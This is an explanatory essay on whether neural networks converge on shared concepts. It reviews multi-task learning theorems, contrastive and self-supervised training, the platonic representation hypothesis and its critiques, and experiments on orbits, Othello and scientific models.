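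The defender is right that people could learn the concept, and Harwood is right that they didn't form it by themselves. Which point matters depends on what we want from the hypothesis. Being able to learn an AI system's concepts is enough if people only need to understand them after finding them, but not if they hope the system will already have a concept of human values that matches theirs. Wentworth's plan falls somewhere in between. Soto worried that if concepts depended heavily on goals, researchers might have to check a system a trillion times during training to catch a strange concept forming. He didn't think the dependence was likely to be that strong, but wanted a more quantitative argument.

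### Averaging over observers

Soto also suggested a way to define natural abstractions without choosing an observer. A property of the world would count as natural if, on average, it is a good summary for most observers and goals. But that average depends on how we weight the observers and goals. If we give every possible scoring rule in the pixel game the same weight, every way of dividing the board is useful equally often, so none is natural. If we count the observers that exist, bacteria and insects dominate the average because they vastly outnumber people. If we count only general agents, we still have to decide how likely each of their possible goals is.

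Soto recognised that choosing the weights would be tricky. He also pointed out that an average is of little use if observers have very different abstractions, so what matters is how much they converge. In the rain-ticket example, one agent's best note records whether the chance of rain is above 20%, and the other's records whether it is above 80%. A compromise note that records whether the chance is above 50% is useless to both, because an agent with that note would buy every 20-cent ticket and refuse every 80-cent one, just as it would with no note.

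## What training on many tasks does to learned representations

An agent with one bit of memory can't serve two goals well, but a large neural network has enough capacity to serve many. Engineers often train one network on many tasks that share most of its layers, with a separate last step for each task. The network's representation, its internal encoding of inputs, then has to work for every task. With enough tasks, it might describe whatever the tasks are about instead of reflecting any one of them.

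Suppose berries differ in two hidden quantities, or factors, and each task draws a line between berries to eat and berries to leave. A network trained on one task can discard everything except which side of the line a berry is on. A network trained on twenty tasks, each weighing the two factors in a different proportion, needs twenty answers for each berry. All of these answers depend on the same two factors, so a layer that encodes both can serve every task.

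### Eight tasks for five factors

In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2023) scrambled five factors into the activity of 500 units, about 4% of which responded to any one input. A second network received this activity and learned several yes-or-no tasks at once. Each task divided the five-dimensional space of factors with a random flat cut, so the answer usually depended on all five.

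They then examined the last shared layer, which had 50 units. They fitted a simple linear readout, a weighted sum of the units' activities, using inputs from one half of the space, and applied it to the other half. This fails on a scrambled code, because a rule that works in one region doesn't carry over to another. They used the test both for sorting inputs into new categories and for recovering the factors' values. The table shows how many tasks the network needed before the readout did well in the unseen half:

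| Training | Over 90% correct on new categories | Values recovered (r² above 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced tasks | 8 | 9 |
| Lopsided tasks, with far more of one answer | 9 | 9 |
| Each task gives feedback in only half the space | 14 | 14 |
| Each input gives feedback on only one task | 11 | 14 |

(An r² of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.)

After training on a single task, the layer collapsed to one dimension. After training on ten tasks, a readout could learn a new task from few examples almost as well as if it had received the five factors directly. The layer also encoded how large each factor was, even though the training had supplied only yes-or-no answers.

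### Reading a position from confidence

Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, explained this with a theorem. Their network receives t noisy readings of the factors, scrambled by a fixed function, and reports how likely it is that the true values lie on a given side of each task's boundary. The correct probability is

p = Φ(k√t / σ),

where σ is the size of the noise, k is the distance from the boundary to the best estimate of the factors, and Φ is the cumulative bell curve. A confident answer therefore means that the estimate is far from the boundary. Without noise, every correct answer would be 0% or 100%, which reveals nothing about distance.

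Suppose there are two factors, σ is 0.2 and t is 20, so each factor's estimate is typically off by about 0.045. If the network gives an 84% chance that x₁ is positive, its estimate of x₁ is about 0.045. If it also gives a 16% chance that x₁ + x₂ is positive, its estimate lies about 0.045 from the line x₁ + x₂ = 0, on the negative side, so its estimate of x₂ is about −0.11. These two answers therefore imply that the chance that x₂ is positive is under 1%, even though the network was never trained on that question.

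The theorem covers D factors under three conditions:

- There are at least D tasks, and their boundaries face in enough different directions to span the space of factors.
- The readings contain some noise.
- The network gives the correct probability for every task.

One can then compute the best estimate of all D factors from the representation. If the network's last step is an ordinary S-shaped function, a weighted sum of the activities approximately recovers each factor. If there are many more random tasks than factors, different factors also lie along perpendicular directions, and Vafidis and colleagues call such a representation disentangled.

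The proof depends mostly on the network's outputs. Since the network computes its answers from the representation, anything that can be worked out from the answers can also be worked out from the representation. The linear form comes partly from the designers' choice of last step. An encrypted representation would satisfy the first part of the theorem if the last step could decrypt it.

The experiments agree well with the theory. Small recurrent networks, which process readings one at a time, learned 24 tasks on two factors. Vafidis and colleagues fitted a readout on three quarters of the space and tested it on the remaining quarter, where it reached a median r² of 0.96, compared with the limit of about 0.976 that noise sets for any observer. Performance was poor with fewer tasks than factors, but small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, did well as soon as there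 were as many tasks as factors.

It also matters when the network is given its goal. In another experiment, a cue indicated which of two tasks applied on each trial. The network kept the difference between the two factors for one task and their sum for the other, and the two factors could not both be recovered from its activity. This fits Wentworth's gooder regulator theorem, which requires the agent to learn its task only after observing the world.

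### The space without the axes

Recovering the space of factors doesn't determine how to divide it into concepts. If x₁ and x₂ lie along perpendicular directions with the same scale, so do x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. A network that encodes the amounts of food and water this way encodes their total and difference the same way, and the theorem doesn't show that either pair is the real concepts.

A limit on the network itself could favour one pair. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) proved that a classifier with enough units recovers the factors its labels depend on, but only up to a linear mixture. To get one unit per factor, they had to add several conditions: the factors and activities can't be negative, there are exactly as many units as factors, and the network keeps its total activity as low as possible. In their simulations, networks recovered the mixture almost perfectly with or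 without the ban on negative activity, but only those with the ban came to have one unit per factor. With fewer units than the labels require, the best code is generally distorted and nonlinear.

### Cities, integers and photographs

The theorem covers idealised tasks, but other researchers have varied the number of tasks in less idealised settings. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small transformers on questions about 5,075 real cities. The training data identified each city by a code number, not its coordinates, and gave the answers to seven kinds of geometric question, such as the distance between two cities or whether two line segments cross.

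Networks trained on a single task arranged the cities very differently depending on the task. The distance task produced thread-like shapes, and the angle task produced a curved sheet. Park also compared networks that had no training tasks in common, using a similarity score that reaches 1 when two networks arrange the cities identically apart from rotation and overall scale. The average score rose as each network learned more tasks, and in the later layers it levelled off at about 0.85 with two or three tasks. In a network trained on all seven tasks, the cities formed a recognisable map of the world when plotted along the main directions of variation.

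This is the clearest evidence here that the effects of a single task on a representation can fade, though they still influenced how the network learned afterwards. Park added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and trained the seven-task network further on questions about them. When the new questions were about angles, the network could also use the new cities in the other tasks. When they were about distances, it could use the cities only for distances. Training on distance questions together with another kind often gave worse results than training on the other kind alone, and the errors in placing the new cities were nearly ten times as large. A network trained with the invented cities from the start placed them normally. Two networks with similar maps can therefore still differ in how they learn something new.

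In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on one to 16 tasks about whole numbers and measured how well a linear readout could recover properties that no training task covered. The average r² rose from 0.20 with one task to 0.37 with 16. For tasks about reorderings of a list, it rose from 0.21 to 0.30, but an untrained network already scored 0.215, so training on one task added nothing. A simpler kind of network showed no such trend on the whole-number tasks.

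These gains are modest, and the choice of tasks often mattered more than their number. Meng and colleagues gave the trained networks 20 examples of a new task, finding the number before a given one:

| Earlier training | Accuracy on the new task |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 4 tasks | 0.3% |
| 8 tasks, including finding the next number | 72% |
| The same mix without finding the next number | 17% |
| 16 tasks, including finding the next number | 21% |
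| The same 16 tasks with twice the training | 36% |

Training on sixteen tasks gave worse results than training on eight, partly because the total amount of training was fixed, so each task got less. The results also varied a lot between the three runs of each kind. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) reports that language models trained to follow instructions similarly did better on tasks close to those in their training, although the trend was not statistically significant.

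In *MTV*, Di, Zhai and Xie (2026) trained image networks at a larger scale, on 10 to 100 million pictures. They started with matching pictures to captions and added three more objectives: predicting hidden or altered parts of a picture, locating named objects, and estimating depth. Adding any one of the three improved scores on every benchmark they report for that comparison. Depth labels contain no names, but adding depth estimation with 50 million pictures raised the larger network's accuracy at naming objects by 2.8 percentage points. Di and colleagues suspect that estimating depth makes a network find the edges of objects.

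Each objective still helped most with the abilities closest to it. Depth training, for example, gave the largest gains in judging depth. The networks' ability to match the same point across different views stopped improving and then declined after more than a billion training samples. Di and colleagues think this is partly because their depth labels came from single pictures, so no objective required different views to agree. These benchmarks measure what the networks can do, but don't show whether they had settled on the same concepts.

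### Many goals from one family

*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that researchers use "task diversity" to mean either more tasks of the same kind or more kinds of task. The difference matters for a player on Harwood's 6-by-6 pixel board that trains on every scoring rule in which a square's correct colour depends only on its row. There are 2^6 = 64 such rules, and following them all requires the player to record the cursor's row, which takes 2.58 bits. An observer could tell from this memory that all the rules were about rows, but not which of the 64 the player was following. Under the rim-and-inner rule, a player that knows only the row can get at most 28 of the 36 squares right.

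Training on more tasks therefore removes the influence of any single goal, but not of whoever chose the family of tasks. Vafidis and colleagues suggest that individuals will converge on a shared representation if their everyday tasks are similar and together span the underlying factors. This is plausible for people, but it explains the convergence partly by the similarity of their tasks.

The factors can also be useless for a family of tasks. Johnston and Fusi divided each factor into ranges, which split the space into cells, and labelled each cell "yes" or "no" at random. With two ranges per factor, there are 32 cells and about 4.3 billion possible tasks. In only about one in 45,000 of these can a single flat cut separate the centres of the "yes" cells from the centres of the "no" cells. Networks trained on random tasks of this kind didn't recover the factors in a form that carried over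 to new regions, however many tasks they learned. This is Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem in practice, since the factors have no special status when every division of the cells counts equally.

Another of their experiments supports the defender's position. A network trained on 15 flat-cut tasks and 45 random ones still developed a strongly linear code for the factors. The flat-cut tasks all reinforced the same five directions, while each random task pushed the network's representation in a different direction. So the factors don't have to matter for most tasks, as long as a fair number of tasks share them and the rest have little in common.

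### Factors that no task separates

Training does little to make a network encode a factor that none of its tasks uses. Zhou and Klindt's theorem does not constrain such factors. In their simulations, the share of the variation that an ordinary linear readout could recover levelled off at about the share of directions that the labels used. If the labels depend on five of 20 independent directions, the readout recovers about a quarter of the variation, even with perfect training. Johnston and Fusi expect unused factors to remain in the network's activity, but not in a form that carries over to new situations.

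When few factors are active at once, they can be identified from fewer directions than there are factors. Suppose there are three factors, only one is non-zero in each example, and the labels depend on only two directions, x₁ + x₃ and x₂ + x₃. If the two sums are 5 and 0, the active factor is x₁. If they are 0 and 5, it is x₂, and if both are 5, it is x₃. Zhou and Klindt proved a general version of this and recovered the hidden factors almost perfectly with a method that looks for the solution with the fewest active factors.

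Training on more tasks doesn't help if every task has the same gap in its data. Vafidis and colleagues trained networks on 24 tasks with two correlated factors, then tested them on independent combinations of those factors. Performance barely fell until the correlation reached about 0.97, but it dropped sharply when the correlation was perfect. If food and water always come in equal amounts, swapping them never changes the answer to any question, so adding more questions doesn't help. The data must include some exceptions for a network to separate the two factors, though a few are enough.

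The same problem can arise when labels come from a single source. Di and colleagues took all their depth labels from one earlier model and ignored the 10% of pixels in each picture where their network's predictions differed most from those labels. This filters out irregular mistakes, but the new network can learn to predict mistakes that the earlier model makes consistently, so those would pass through the filter.

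## What self-supervised training still takes from its designers

Self-supervised training does not use labels, which reflect the judgement of whoever made them. Instead, a network learns by predicting hidden parts of its data or by matching altered versions of the same data, without any specified use for the data. Even if two such networks formed the same concepts, this would not show that goals played no part, because designers still choose which data to collect, which parts to hide and which alterations the network should ignore.

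### Matching two copies of a picture

Contrastive learning shows most clearly how a goal gets in. Designers take a photograph and make two altered copies, or views, for example by cropping it and shifting its colours. The network then has to pick out a view's partner from among views of other photographs. If s(a, b) is the similarity the network gives to views a and b, the loss for a is

loss = −log₂ [ 2^s(a, b) / Σ 2^s(a, x) ],

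where b is the true partner and the sum runs over b and all the impostors. With three impostors and equal similarities, the loss is 2 bits. If the partner's similarity is 5 higher than the others, the loss falls to about 0.13 bits.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show where this kind of training leads, given enough data and a large enough network. Apart from a constant, the similarity becomes

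s(a, b) = log₂ [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ],

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b turn up as a pair. The network's similarities therefore depend on which views come in pairs, and the designers' alterations decide that. In terms of the information bottleneck, the second view is the target Y.

Suppose the photographs show daisies and tulips, each red or white, and all four combinations are equally common. The best similarities, in bits, depend on the alteration:

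| Two views | Alteration recolours at random | Alteration reshapes at random | Alteration changes neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red daisy, red daisy | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red daisy, white daisy | 1 | never paired | never paired |
| Red daisy, red tulip | never paired | 1 | never paired |

In the first column, the squared distance between the red and white daisies is 1 − 2 × 1 + 1 = 0, so the network maps them to the same point. Anyone sorting the flowers by colour from this representation alone can do no better than guess. The network in the second column sorts the flowers by colour perfectly but can't distinguish a daisy from a tulip.

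Designers alter colours because two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so a network could match them by colour alone and learn little about objects. Real networks lose less information than the table suggests, because engineers usually discard the last few layers after training. In experiments that Ting Chen and colleagues published in 2020, a classifier had to identify which of four rotations had been applied to a picture. It was right 67.6% of the time using the layer that engineers keep and 25.6% using the final layer, where guessing gives 25%. But nothing in the training requires the network to keep such information, so it may still be lost.

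Yonglong Tian and colleagues argued in 2020 that the best views share exactly the information the later task needs, so no choice of views is best for every task. They tested this with digits that moved across background photographs. When the two views shared only the background, the network learned hardly anything about the digit or its position.

In 2021, Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues proved that training with alterations can separate content from style. They assumed that hidden content and style factors produce each picture and that alterations change only the style. Under some further conditions, a network that gives a picture and its altered version the same code, while keeping different pictures apart, recovers all of the content and none of the style. The theorem defines content as whatever the alterations leave unchanged. It holds whether or not a designer recolours the flowers,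 but colour counts as style only if they do.

### Hidden patches and chosen photographs

Other networks learn by filling in gaps. Language models predict the next word, and the masked autoencoder that Kaiming He and colleagues introduced in 2021 receives a quarter of a picture and reconstructs the rest. Huh and colleagues describe this as training on randomly sampled reconstruction tasks, but the designers choose what to sample from. If they hid only one small patch at a time, the network could often fill it in by extending the surrounding texture. Hiding most of the picture makes the shapes of objects more useful for reconstruction. Training a network to predict exact pixels also rewards it for recording fine detail that someone naming the object would ignore.

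Designers also choose the pictures. Meta's vision network DINOv3 learned from 1.7 billion images. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, report that these came from a pool of about 17 billion, which included public Instagram posts and street views. *DINOv3* (2025) compares networks trained on this selection with networks trained on unselected images, using other tasks such as recognising objects, identifying species and finding pictures of the same Paris landmark. These tasks helped the designers decide which pictures to use, even though nobody labelled the pictures for them.

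### The platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues think designers' choices matter less as networks improve. Their platonic representation hypothesis is that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on one statistical model of reality.

The mathematical argument assumes a world of separate events, which a camera records as pictures and a writer records as sentences, both without losing information. Two observations count as a pair if they occur close together in time. Each picture stands for exactly one event, so pictures pair up as often as their events do, and the same is true of sentences. The best similarities for a network to learn depend only on these frequencies, so a network that sees only pictures and one that reads only sentences should learn the same similarities.

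The argument is sound, but someone has to decide how close in time two observations must be to count as close. If the limit is a minute, a barn in snow is paired with other snowy scenes. If the limit is a year, it is also paired with the same barn in summer, and training rewards the network less for recording the season. Recolouring the flowers also breaks the assumption that an observation loses nothing. Huh and colleagues recognise that their proof doesn't cover observations that lose information, and that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech".

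Huh and colleagues also gave evidence from existing networks. Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on more tasks represented pictures more similarly to one another. To compare vision with language, they used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they measured the overlap between its ten nearest neighbours in a vision network and its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model. Better language models overlapped more with vision networks, but the overlap reached only 0.16, or 1.6 neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.01 by chance. They left open whether 0.16 means weak agreement or strong agreement with a lot of noise.

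### Correcting for chance and looking closer

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two reasons large networks can look similar that have nothing to do with the world. Some similarity scores rise with the number of units in a layer, even when the representations are unrelated. Researchers also usually report the best match between any two layers, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers that could match by chance. Two networks of 12 layers have 144 pairs, and networks of 24 and 32 layers have 768.

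To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, and repeated the whole calculation many times, including the search for the best layers. They then counted only the part of the real score above τ, the level that 95% of shuffled scores stay below:

corrected score = (score − τ) / (1 − τ).

If τ is 0.2, for example, a score of 0.3 becomes 0.125. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models and measured how strongly similarity rose with the language model's ability:

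| Measure of similarity | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| CKA, which compares the overall layout | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance, which also compares the overall layout | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

So better networks agree more about which things are close to one another, but there is little evidence that they agree more about the overall layout. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also reports, for 204 pairs, that the trend gets weaker as the test requires closer agreement about distances. This weakens the natural abstraction hypothesis less than the platonic one, because two minds can sort animals into the same groups without agreeing on how similar a cat is to a dog.

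Neighbours become a stricter test when there are more pictures to choose from. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the comparison set:

| Pictures and captions in the set | Overlap of ten nearest | Overlap of single nearest |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

In a small set, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. In a large set, the vision network's nearest neighbour can be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger sets, so the measure alone doesn't explain the drop between vision and language. When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of the set, the overlap between vision and language stayed steady. Richer captions helped only up to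 about 100 to 250 words. These results are good evidence that the two kinds of network share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently.

It is less clear whether agreement is still rising. Koepke and colleagues found that recent language models no longer follow the earlier trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) traced part of this to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between a general-knowledge score and agreement with a vision network was 0.46 on the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 on detailed captions that people wrote carefully. Cutting the detailed captions to a tenth of their length lowered it only to 0.59. The overlap between vision and language rose above 0.3 on better captions, compared with about 0.5 for two networks of the same kind. But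 these comparisons used sets of 1,024, so they don't answer Koepke's point about fine detail.

Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, found that no linear translation lines up existing vision and language representations. They attribute this to the data themselves and expect some of the gap to remain however large networks become. Systems whose vision and language parts matched better also made fewer mistakes on tasks that people find easy.

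### Predicting orbits without forces

Similarity scores compare networks with one another, not with the world. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used a simulated world whose laws they knew. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences of planets orbiting suns to predict each next position, and its predictions were almost perfect (r² above 0.9999).

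They then tested whether the network had learned Newton's mechanics by training it a little further to predict the force on each planet, reasoning that a network that already used forces would learn this easily. After training on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's, and three left out the distance to the sun.

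The test is a little harsh because the simulated planets didn't pull on one another, so each followed a fixed ellipse, which Johannes Kepler's geometric laws describe without any forces. A planet's mass also hardly affects its own orbit, so the positions contain almost no information about that mass, which is one of the quantities in Newton's formula. But the positions do contain the distance, so these limitations don't easily explain why the network failed to use it consistently.

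Vafa and colleagues found a clearer pattern in the board game Othello. They trained networks on lists of moves, then had them reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong but still allowed exactly the right next moves. The networks seemed to merge positions that allow the same next moves, which is sensible if the only goal is to predict legal next moves. Shalizi and Moore's causal states would keep two such positions apart if they led to different games later.

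Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, showed how much the design matters. Vafa's network had to learn positions as 7,000 separate symbols per coordinate, with no indication that neighbouring symbols meant neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers and added some noise during training, so that small errors wouldn't build up. They then varied how many past positions the network could see, and measured how well a linear readout recovered each quantity (r²):

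| Quantity | Network sees 2 positions | Network sees 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Shape of the ellipse | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Both networks had the same kind of data and the same objective, but the designers' choice of memory length determined whether a network worked more like Newton, calculating forces, or more like Kepler, fitting ellipses. The longer memory, which led to ellipses, also gave more accurate long-range predictions, so selecting the better predictor would have favoured that method. The two methods would differ more if something knocked a planet off course, because a network that calculates forces could continue from the new position and speed, while one that fits ellipses would first need to see some of the new orbit.

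Wentworth and Lorell's theory gives a reason to expect ellipses here. Any stretch of an orbit is enough to work out the ellipse and the planet's timing along it, and two stretches share no other information. The ellipse with its timing is therefore a natural latent of the orbit, whereas the force changes from moment to moment. Newton's law is a better summary for someone who also wants to predict falling apples and tides, but the training data contained neither.

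### Shared data or a shared world

In February 2026, a critic of the platonic hypothesis proposed a more ordinary explanation for the convergence. Vision networks learn from photographs of things people thought worth photographing, and language models learn from what people wrote about much the same things, such as cars. The networks also have similar designs. On this view, a network trained only on data about galaxies or protein folding might form quite different concepts. Pooling all the data wouldn't make the concepts neutral, because people also chose the instruments and what to point them at.

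Some evidence suggests that models resemble one another partly because they share data and design. Koepke and colleagues say that we should expect models trained on overlapping internet data to agree on broad categories. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models scored 0.864 for similarity and trained ones only 0.612, and concludes that much of the similarity comes from a shared design. But the scores use CKA, a similarity measure that Gröger and colleagues found unreliable without correction, so chance may account for part of the 0.864.

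Models of matter are a better test, because their data are mostly chemical structures and simulations. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. The better a model predicted the energy of a material, the more its representation resembled that of the best model, as the platonic hypothesis predicts. But on familiar materials, models with different designs and the same training data had more similar representations than models with the same design and different data. On large, unfamiliar molecules, nearly all the models did badly, and their representations grouped by design instead.

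Raugel and colleagues came closest to varying the data alone. They trained three copies of one network from scratch, each on 10 million images. One copy saw everyday photographs, one saw satellite pictures and one saw microscope pictures of cells. They then tested how well each copy's activity predicted the brain activity of people looking at everyday scenes. All three improved with training, and even the satellite and cell networks partly matched the early visual areas of the brain, but the network trained on everyday photographs matched best in most regions. The type of data clearly matters. However, the everyday test pictures favoured that network, and satellite pictures differ from everyday photographs both in who chose them and in which part of the world they show.

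The shared-data explanation is also incomplete. People may treat a car as one thing partly because its parts move together and it looks much the same from one day to the next. If the world shaped human concepts in this way, photographs and text carry some of the world's structure, and networks could converge because of both that structure and their shared training data. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) calls separating the two effects an open question.

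An experiment could separate them by varying the world and the way of gathering data independently. Park already does part of this in simulation by keeping the world apart from the process that generates data about it. Researchers could build two simulated worlds with different kinds of objects and gather data from each in two ways, say with a camera that follows a simulated person's interests and a sonar that drifts at random. After training networks of one design on each of the four datasets, they could present the same new scenes to all of them, through whichever sensor each network uses. The two explanations predict different similarities, after correction for chance:

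| What two networks share | If the world's structure is responsible | If the way of gathering data is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Only the world | High | Low |
| Only the way of gathering data | Low | High |
| Neither | Low | Low |

Any similarity left in the last row would probably come from the networks' common design. The researchers would need to check small neighbourhoods as well as large ones, because networks can agree about broad categories while disagreeing about their members. They would also need to vary the alterations and the hidden parts, because two networks that had both learned to ignore colour would agree about flowers for that reason alone.
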